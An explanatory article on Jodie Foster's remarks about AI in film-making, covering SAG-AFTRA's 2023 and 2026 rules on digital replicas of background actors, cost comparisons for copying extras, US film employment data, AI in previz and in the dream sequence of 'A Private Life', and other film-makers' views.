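SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* requires a studio to give an extra 48 hours' notice before scanning them, or to tell them at booking if that is later. The extra must sign or initial a separate consent. The studio also needs the extra's consent to a "reasonably specific description" of the use before putting the replica into material the extra never filmed, unless the scene stays substantially as scripted or performed.

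The pay depends on what the studio does with the replica:

| What the studio does | What the extra receives |
|---|---|
| Scans the extra on a day of other work for the film | Normal pay, with the scan counted as working time |
| Scans the extra on a separate day | One day's pay |
| Uses the replica as an extra in the same film | Nothing more |
| Uses the replica in a principal role in the same film | An actor's minimum for each day the part would have taken, and possibly residuals |
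| Uses the replica in another film | A separately bargained fee of at least one day's pay |

When the studio hires an extra, it can't also obtain consent to use the extra's digital copy in another film. This matters because an extra who needs the job would find it hard to refuse.

If a studio uses a speaking actor's replica for scenes the actor would otherwise have performed in person, it generally owes the actor for the days of work saved, whereas an extra gets no additional pay even if their replica appears in ten more scenes of the same film.

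In SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024), an extra complains that the contract pays for a day of scanning when a complicated scene can take several days to film. The union replies that studios must hire a required number of human extras, so they have little reason to pay for expensive replicas as well.

SAG-AFTRA's *Background Actors Contracts Digest* (2024) lists those numbers as 85 extras for a feature film and 25 for television. Beyond that, a production may hire non-union extras, and the contract does not stop it from using replicas instead. On a feature film, the rule protects every place in a ballroom scene with 60 guests, but only 0.3% of the places in a stadium crowd of 26,000.

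The rules for extras also apply only in Los Angeles, Sacramento, San Diego, San Francisco, Las Vegas, Hawaii and the area within 300 miles of New York. The Las Vegas race is the only one in *F1* that takes place in any of these areas.

The contract explicitly excludes tiling from the replica rules. A studio can therefore film 20 extras in ten blocks of seats and multiply them without asking for their consent, and the replica rules don't entitle them to more than their pay for the time they worked. An older clause about doubling extras with digital technology still applies alongside the new rules.

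SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't be scanned. The union argues that producers already did this, and that extras now at least learn of the requirement before they accept the job. Several extras had told LAist that studios scanned them without warning and that they were afraid to object in case nobody hired them again.

### What the union and the studios wanted in 2023

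During the strike, a union negotiator said the studios wanted to pay extras for one day, scan them and then reuse their likenesses "for the rest of eternity". The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, denied this. Its *Statement from Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* said that the proposal covered only the film for which the studio had hired the extra, and that any other use would need the extra's consent and a further payment.

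The studios also proposed to ask for an extra's permission once, after hiring, while the union wanted its members to bargain over every use. Under the contract, a studio must bargain again for every new film, as the union had asked, but it can put a replica into more scenes of the same film without paying more.

Neither side wanted to ban replicas. Union officials told LAist that a replica could let an actor take part in two productions at once, provided the actor was paid properly for both. An extra has much less to gain from this than a star, because a studio rarely needs one particular face in a crowd.

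About 84,200 of the union's 160,000 active members had worked as extras at some point, and more than 30,000 had done so in the year before the strike. For some of them, this work is a main source of income.

### What changed on 1 July 2026

The union and the studios reached a new agreement on 2 May 2026, and the members approved it on 4 June, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026). The agreement took effect the day after Foster's talk.

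The most useful change for extras is a broader definition of a replica. The 2023 rules covered only replicas made with the extra's "physical participation", which in practice meant a scan. Studios can now build a replica from the footage they shoot for the film. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that the same protections now apply to these replicas.

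The agents' summary lists several other new limits:

- A studio needs an "articulable business reason" to scan someone, though it doesn't automatically have to tell the person what the reason is.
- During a strike, it can't use a replica where it would need the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work.
- It must restrict access to replicas and protect them from copying. If it sells a replica, it remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union has approved the buyer and the buyer has accepted the same rules.
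- If it licenses performances to an outside company to train a commercial AI system open to the public, it must tell the union and, if asked, discuss payment.

Hochfeld (2026) reports in *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* that the number of extras a television programme must hire on union terms rose from 25 to 26. The requirement of 85 for films now clearly applies to streaming films that last at least 85 minutes and cost $30 million or more. Producers also automatically get waivers to film large, undirected crowds going about their normal business. A Grand Prix crowd seems to fit that description.

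None of these changes requires a studio to pay for each copy of an extra. The exclusion for tiling probably still applies, since the summary mentions no change to it.

### Performers who never existed

The union has separate rules for what the 2023 contract calls a synthetic performer, a digital figure that looks like a real person but not like anyone identifiable. It is not a replica, no human voices it, and the studio has hired nobody for the role. From 2023, a studio using generative AI to make such a figure for a part that would have gone to a union performer had to notify the union and bargain over payment.

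Many people expected the union to ask for more in 2026. The "Tilly Tax", named after the computer-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood, would have required producers to pay a human performer's wage into a compensation fund whenever a synthetic performer took a part. Two studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* said the idea was a non-starter, because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical and studios dislike making rules for technology not yet in regular use.

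The union settled for a promise from the studios that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica, which is based on someone who can refuse and is normally entitled to pay. If the union thinks a producer has broken the agreement, it can go to arbitration and seek more than a human performer would have earned.

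The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty itself deters producers. He expects each case to take about a month, which is a long time for a producer with a filming schedule. That reasoning is more convincing for a leading role than for the back row of a stadium, where a producer could more easily hire a few extras or leave the seats empty.

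The synthetic-performer rules in the 2023 contract would not cover spectators like those in *F1*, because the contract does not count conventional computer-generated imagery and visual effects as generative AI. A studio that animates its crowd as Framestore did therefore doesn't have to give notice or bargain under those rules.

### Foster's rule in dollars

The minimum pay for an extra rose from $224 to $231 a day on 1 July 2026, according to the AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). Since 6 September, the studio has also paid pension and health contributions of 21.5%.

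Suppose a film has already hired the 85 extras it must have and wants another 20 people in the crowd for one day. For simplicity, everyone earns the union minimum, although the film could hire these 20 outside the union. It has three options:

- **Hire 20 people:** 20 × $231 = $4,620
- **Copy one person under the contract:** 1 × $231 = $231
- **Copy one person under Foster's rule:** 20 × $231 = $4,620

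| | People paid | Each receives | Wages | Wages and contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 20 people | 20 | $231 | $4,620 | $5,613 |
| Copy one, under the contract | 1 | $231 | $231 | $281 |
| Copy one, under Foster's rule | 1 | $4,620 | $4,620 | $5,613 |

Copying one person under the contract saves $4,389 in wages, or 95%. If the studio scans one of the 85 extras during a normal working day, it saves the whole $4,620.

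Foster's rule removes the saving on wages, but it gives all 20 people's pay to one extra. The other 19 still lose the day's work and receive nothing, even though her complaint was that the industry is "getting rid of a lot of jobs".

The rule could still help the other 19 by making copying unattractive. A studio that has to pay $4,620 either way also has to pay artists to make and place the copies, so it might as well hire 20 people. But real extras cost more than their wages. Andrew Susskind, a former producer who teaches film at Drexel University, pointed out to LAist that studios also save on meals and costumes. Overtime adds to the difference. An extra's normal day is eight hours, and the next two hours pay time and a half:

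$231 ÷ 8 × 1.5 × 2 = $86.63

For 20 extras working a ten-hour day, that comes to about $1,733. If Foster's rule counted only the basic daily rate for each copy, a studio that copied one person would save that amount, plus the cost of food and clothes. Copying would then pay off only if the effects work cost less than those savings.

A fund like the one in the "Tilly Tax" would help the 19 more directly. The studio could pay the copied extra for one day and put the remaining $4,389 into the fund for extras who had lost work. This would cost the studio as much as Foster's rule.

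Her words can also mean using an actor in 20 different films. In that case the contract already provides most of what she wants, since each new film requires fresh consent and at least a day's pay, which comes to at least $4,620 for 20 films at the current rate.

The closest existing rule for a single production is in advertising. SAG-AFTRA says that under the 2025 commercials contract, an advertiser that uses a replica to generate a performance must pay one and a half times the session fee, the basic payment for a day's filming. When the commercial runs, the performer also receives the same further fees as for appearing in person, according to DLA Piper (2025). The studios' opponents can therefore point to an industry that already pays for replica performances, although it pays for each performance rather than for each copy in the picture.

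### The trouble with counting copies

In Apple's stadium, each of the 20 extras stood in for 1,300 people. Under Foster's rule, each would earn $300,300 for the day at the current rate, and the crowd would cost just over $6 million. No studio would pay that for a background, so studios would show fewer seats or find another way to fill them.

The union and the studios would also have to agree on what counts as one use. An extra might appear in 20 seats in one shot, or in one seat in 20 shots. Some copies would be recognisable and others would be a few blurred dots of colour. The rule for speaking actors avoids this problem by counting the days of work that a replica saves, and a similar rule for extras would be much easier to apply than counting copies.

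Enforcement would also be difficult. Rubalcaba had no way of knowing whether her replica was in the finished series, and an extra can hardly search every crowd for their own face. The union would need the studio's records of which replicas its artists used and where.

The hardest cases are figures that combine several people. In a crowd like the one in *F1*, a recording of one performer cheering could be used to animate 300 digital spectators, with invented faces and with clothes copied from photographs of real fans. Foster's rule doesn't settle whether the studio has used that performer once, 300 times or not at all.

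A high price for copying real extras would also make invented ones more attractive. A studio could animate the whole crowd or generate it with AI, and it would then have no copied extras to pay 20 times. The 2026 contract gives the union a way to challenge AI-generated figures that take human roles, but neither that rule nor Foster's would cover an ordinary animated crowd.

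## AI in other film jobs, and the uses Foster defends

American film production has lost more than a third of its jobs since October 2022, so Foster was right that the industry is "getting rid of a lot of jobs". It is much harder to show that AI is the reason, because more than half of the loss came before AI could produce usable video, and film workers also lost jobs to strikes, studio cutbacks and filming abroad.

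### What the payroll figures show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives ten years of employment figures for US film and video production. Employment peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and had fallen 36%, to 185,200, by February 2026. The figures come from a monthly government survey that asks a large sample of employers how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. The survey leaves out the self-employed and strikers who were off the payroll for that whole period.

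| Period | Change in jobs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2023 | −37,300 | Studios cut back after the streaming boom |
| April to October 2023 | −47,700 | Writers and then actors went on strike |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | +28,700 | Production resumed |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | −47,600 | Cutbacks, filming abroad and mergers continued, and AI tools improved |

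The bureau says the strikes contributed to the decline after 2022 and doesn't mention AI.

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that made video clips of up to a minute from a typed description, in February 2024. By then, production had lost 56,300 jobs, or 54% of the total decline. Even if AI caused all the net losses after that date, it would explain less than half of the decline.

Starting from October 2022 also makes the decline look steeper. Streaming companies were still making an unusually large number of films and series that year, and production employment averaged about 280,000, compared with 244,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. The 2025 average was 193,000, which is 31% below 2022 but 21% below 2019. About two-fifths of the jobs lost between 2022 and 2025 were ones the industry had added after 2019.

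Over the most recent year, from February 2025 to February 2026, production lost 12,100 jobs, but from January 2025 to January 2026 it gained 3,600. The February 2026 figure was preliminary and 15,000 below January's, so it may exaggerate the fall.

The production figures also leave out some of the people most exposed to AI. The government puts companies that specialise in editing, effects and other post-production work in a separate category. The effects artists at a London company such as Framestore don't appear in American figures at all. Many effects artists could therefore have lost their jobs to AI without much change in the production figures.

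A later count, published the day news of Foster's remark spread, is too broad to settle this. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026) reported that the two industries together had 321,700 jobs, including those in recording studios and cinemas. Cinemas alone had 116,900 jobs in February.

### Other reasons for the losses

The streaming boom ended before the strikes began. Studios had spent heavily to attract subscribers, but in 2022 Netflix began losing them and investors started to ask for profits. The American television channel FX counted about 600 new and returning scripted series in English in 2022 and 516 in 2023. The strikes account for some of that drop, but studios had already begun ordering fewer series.

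Filming abroad may be an even bigger cause. In October 2026, several Hollywood unions published a report on where the major American studios make their films and series. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* summarises its findings:

| Share made partly or mainly in the United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Major studios' films | 66% | 54% |
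| Cast and crew on those studios' films | 72% | 43% |
| Television episodes | 96% | 70% |
| Cast and crew on television | 86% | 58% |

The share of cast and crew fell much further than the share of films, which suggests that the biggest productions were the most likely to leave. If the studios had employed the same number of people throughout, the number working on films made at least partly in America would have fallen by 1 − 43 ÷ 72, or 40%. That is slightly more than the whole fall in the payroll figures. The two periods may not match, and the unions want help to keep production at home, but a decline of this size could happen without AI. *F1* itself is an American company's film that gave a lot of work to people in Britain.

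Mergers eliminate jobs too, though many are in offices rather than on film sets. Paramount laid off about 1,000 people in October 2025, less than three months after it merged with the production company Skydance.

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, by the economist Joseph Politano (2026), finds that creative industries more widely, including publishing and graphic design, lost more than 200,000 American jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Earlier losses were as heavy and prolonged only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but this time there was no general recession. Politano thinks it is extremely difficult to prove how many of the jobs were lost because of AI. Media companies keep quiet about using it because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights, which American law doesn't grant for purely machine-made work. According to *Creative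 Jobs Have Plummeted Amid the AI Boom* (Gil, 2026), Politano also suspects media mergers, production moving overseas and the popularity of social media influencers.

Local figures have the same limitation. *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New York has lost a quarter of its film jobs. Florida, an urban theorist who popularised the term "creative class", expects AI to take the "grind-out jobs" and spare the more creative ones. Otis College (2026), an art school in Los Angeles, reports that California's creative economy shrank by 2.9% in a year and blames structural changes in film, television and traditional media. Those changes could include AI, but they could also include studios moving their filming to places such as London.

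Britain's figures are less direct. Bectu, the union for British film and television crews, surveyed workers in early 2024 and found that 68% of respondents were out of work. In a second survey later that year, 52% were. People without work may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages don't apply to the whole workforce. The British Film Institute reported that spending on film and high-end television production in Britain rose by 31% in 2024, to £5.6 billion, mostly from foreign companies. The timing of the slump and partial recovery fits the American strikes better than the spread of AI, which kept improving throughout.

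### Forecasts and vacancies

In January 2024, the consultancy CVL Economics published a study for several artists' groups, including the Animation Guild. The study surveyed 300 entertainment executives and estimated that generative AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. People often quote this forecast as a count of lost jobs, but it includes jobs that companies might merge or change as well as those they might cut. Politano's figure for lost creative jobs is close to the estimate but doesn't confirm it, because his figure covers different industries and includes losses from every cause.

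The Los Angeles Times found that almost 30 of 250 vacancies at the main studios, or about 12%, involved AI at the end of June 2026, as Bahamonde (2026) reports in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza*. The studios are evidently serious about the technology, whatever they say in public. But AI engineering jobs are of little use to extras or make-up artists, and the count doesn't show how many other jobs the studios had stopped advertising.

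### Previz by hand and with AI

Foster told Lynton that AI was good for "small helpful things" such as previz. Previz is a full-time job for people at specialist companies, and a big action film may need a team of them for months.

An artist traditionally makes a previz scene in these steps:

1. The artist reads the script, looks at any storyboards (drawings of the planned shots) and asks the director what the scene should do.
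2. The artist builds a simple digital copy of the set, with the walls, roads and vehicles at their real sizes.
3. The artist puts in plain figures for the actors and animates their main movements.
4. The artist places a virtual camera in the scene and gives it the same lens and sensor size as the real one.
5. An editor puts the shots in order with temporary sound. The director watches them and asks for changes.

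The measurements help the crew as well as the director. The distance a camera needs is:

distance = width of the subject × focal length ÷ width of the sensor

Suppose a director wants a racing car 5.5 metres long to fill the width of the frame, using a 50 mm lens and a sensor 25 mm wide. The camera has to be 5.5 × 50 ÷ 25 = 11 metres away. If there are only 8 metres between the car and the pit wall, the crew needs a lens of about 36 mm. Discovering this in previz costs much less than discovering it on the morning of filming.

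A director can give a video model a written description or a storyboard and get a few seconds of video within minutes. The clips have textures, weather and lighting that a rough previz usually lacks. The director can also ask for ten versions and discard nine, which would be too much to ask of an artist. The clips help the director choose a mood or explain an idea to an investor.

AI is less helpful for planning a stunt. The model generates a picture of a pit lane without first building one to scale, so the distance between the car and the wall may not be consistent. If the director asks for the camera to move a metre to the left, the garage may have a different door in the next version. Artists can avoid much of this by building a simple scene themselves and having AI add the detail. This preserves the measurements, and the work still needs an artist.

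Using AI for previz reduces jobs when a studio that used to hire ten artists for six months now hires four, but not when a director could never have afforded an artist. Young artists who lose this work would also lose a way to learn about lenses and staging from experienced directors. Foster's two opinions are therefore harder to reconcile than they sound, because one of the uses she recommends could eliminate some of the jobs she worries about.

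### The dream in Foster's own film

Saperstein calls the film with the AI-assisted dream "My Private Life", but its English title is *A Private Life*, as the Cannes Film Festival's *Vie privée* confirms. Rebecca Zlotowski directed this French mystery, in which Foster plays Lilian Steiner, a Paris psychiatrist who suspects that one of her patients was murdered. Lilian reluctantly visits a hypnotist and has a vision in which she seems to have known the patient in another life.

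In a January 2026 interview with Larsen, *Why Jodie Foster says after 'A Private Life' she may not act*, Foster explained how they made the sequence. Zlotowski gave the AI "almost hypnotic keywords" about Lilian's thoughts, and it produced images from them. The crew then projected images around Foster in a circular room like those used for filming conversations in cars. They added a mirrored floor, so whatever appeared at the top of the picture also appeared at the bottom. The camera recorded Foster and the projections together.

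"None of that's CGI," Foster said. She seems to have meant that nobody added the background after filming. But the images came from a computer, as Zlotowski says in the press kit, Frenetic Films' *Vie privée*. Zlotowski wanted their strange, artificial texture because she thought it resembled that of dreams and repressed memories. She told The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, "I scripted ideas that became images."

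Some of the images had obvious mistakes. Foster remembered figures whose feet pointed the wrong way and who seemed to walk backward. Zlotowski kept the mistakes because they made the scene feel more like the unconscious. Foster told Lynton in Aspen that the images "made no sense" but that the sequence worked.

This is nearly the opposite of what she noticed in *F1*. She thought a computer would write exactly the right line for the moment, whereas the AI in *A Private Life* was useful because it got things wrong. Both are plausible results of the same technology. A language model tends towards familiar sentences, and an image or video model can produce pictures that look convincing but get the legs wrong.

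The sequence also helps explain what Foster means by "dominating" AI, a word she had already used in the January interview. Zlotowski decided what the scene was for, wrote the descriptions, chose what to keep and filmed a real actress in front of it. But she didn't control every detail of the images, and she couldn't have planned the backward feet. Her control was looser than a director's control over a set designer, who can explain a choice and correct it. Foster hopes that if people can control AI consistently, "we will be able to make things that reflect us".

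Zlotowski defended her choice by pointing out that Alfred Hitchcock had hired the surrealist painter Salvador Dalí to design the dream in *Spellbound* (1945). "He had this tool. We have other ones," she told The JC. The comparison is a good argument for strange images in a film about psychoanalysis, but it doesn't answer concerns about employment well, because Hitchcock's producer had to pay a person for the designs. Zlotowski could also have asked a painter or an animator. The sequence still needed a camera crew, an actress, and people to set up the room and its floor, so AI replaced at most part of the work. Neither Zlotowski nor Foster has said what the images cost, or whether anyone would have designed them by hand if AI hadn't been available.

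The critic for Film Obsessive disliked the use of generative AI for the surreal backgrounds, calling it the film's "first prominent wrinkle".

### Writing, effects, editing and dubbing

AI affects other film jobs unevenly. The writers' contract protects the pay and credit of people who write scripts, but studios also pay readers to summarise the scripts they receive and recommend the promising ones. A language model can summarise a script in seconds. A reader who loses that work has no claim to a screenwriter's credit, and audiences would not know that software had replaced the reader.

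In visual effects, AI most often takes over repetitive jobs such as tracing outlines, but it can also make complete shots. In July 2025, Netflix announced that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the team had finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with ordinary effects tools, and that the series couldn't have afforded the shot otherwise.

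If he was right about the budget, no effects artist lost work on that shot. But the producers of the next series may choose the faster method even if they can afford the ordinary one. The "ten times faster" figure comes from a company with an interest in lower costs, and it applies to one sequence, not to the time or staff needed for the whole series.

About 30 to 35 people worked on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, Zack London's film with AI-generated visuals. Foster says in the press kit for *A Private Life* that a big American production can have 170 people on set. Her figure leaves out everyone who works on a film before and after the shoot, so the real gap is probably wider. But the gap doesn't measure lost jobs, because London would almost certainly not have had the money to make a conventional science fiction film.

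Editors have used software to transcribe and search footage for years, and AI makes it easier to find every take in which an actor says a line a certain way. Editors still choose between takes by taste, as Mirrione did on *F1*. Newer tools can also change the footage. In March 2026, Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. Its models learn from a production's own footage and can help relight a shot or fill in something the crew failed to film. That could save the production the cost of another day of shooting, but the cast and crew would lose a day's pay.

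Replacement may be easiest to see in dubbing. For the American release of the Swedish film *Watch the Skies* in May 2025, the original actors recorded their lines again in English, and software from the company Flawless changed their mouths on screen to match. The actors got extra work and kept their own voices, but the film no longer needed a separate English cast. Amazon went further and put AI-generated English voices on several Japanese animated films and series. Viewers and voice actors complained about the flat performances, and Amazon withdrew some of the dubs in December 2025. The audience could protect the actors' jobs in this case only because the AI voices were noticeably bad.

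### What other film-makers think

Jerry Bruckheimer, who produced *F1*, said in 2024 that AI would not replace actors or key crew. Extras, script readers and junior effects artists are not usually considered key crew, so he could be right about actors and key crew while Foster is right about the others. He also said it before AI video tools had improved much.

Steven Soderbergh, who directed *Ocean's Eleven*, treats AI as another tool. In his documentary about John Lennon's last interview, he used it to make surreal images for parts of the conversation that had no obvious visuals. Zlotowski's use of AI was similar and has the same justification, because neither of them asked viewers to believe a camera had recorded the images.

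Steven Spielberg doesn't want AI to make creative decisions for him or collaborate with him as he works out his ideas. He told Reuters in June 2025 that he hadn't used it on any of his films but was open to using it for budgeting and planning. He also worries that it could eliminate jobs, as he has seen a new technology do before. He had planned to use animated models for many of the dinosaur shots in *Jurassic Park* (1993) until he saw what computer graphics could do. He said the change had made certain careers "somewhat extinct". Phil Tippett, who had been in charge of the models, stayed on to supervise the digital dinosaurs' movement, but many model animators didn't move into new roles like his.

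The actor and writer Seth Rogen objects to AI in writing for a different reason. He thinks writing is the slow process of working out a script, so a person who would rather leave that to a machine shouldn't be a writer. Better models would not change his mind, because he isn't objecting to the quality of their output. His argument is less persuasive to a producer, who may care only about getting a usable script.

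Spielberg and Foster both accept some use of AI in film-making. Spielberg would allow it to help with planning, which could include some previz, and Foster wants film-makers to stay in charge of it. In the dream sequence, Zlotowski let AI supply images that she hadn't imagined herself. Foster sees this as a successful example of a film-maker controlling AI, but Spielberg would probably see it as the kind of creative help he doesn't want.
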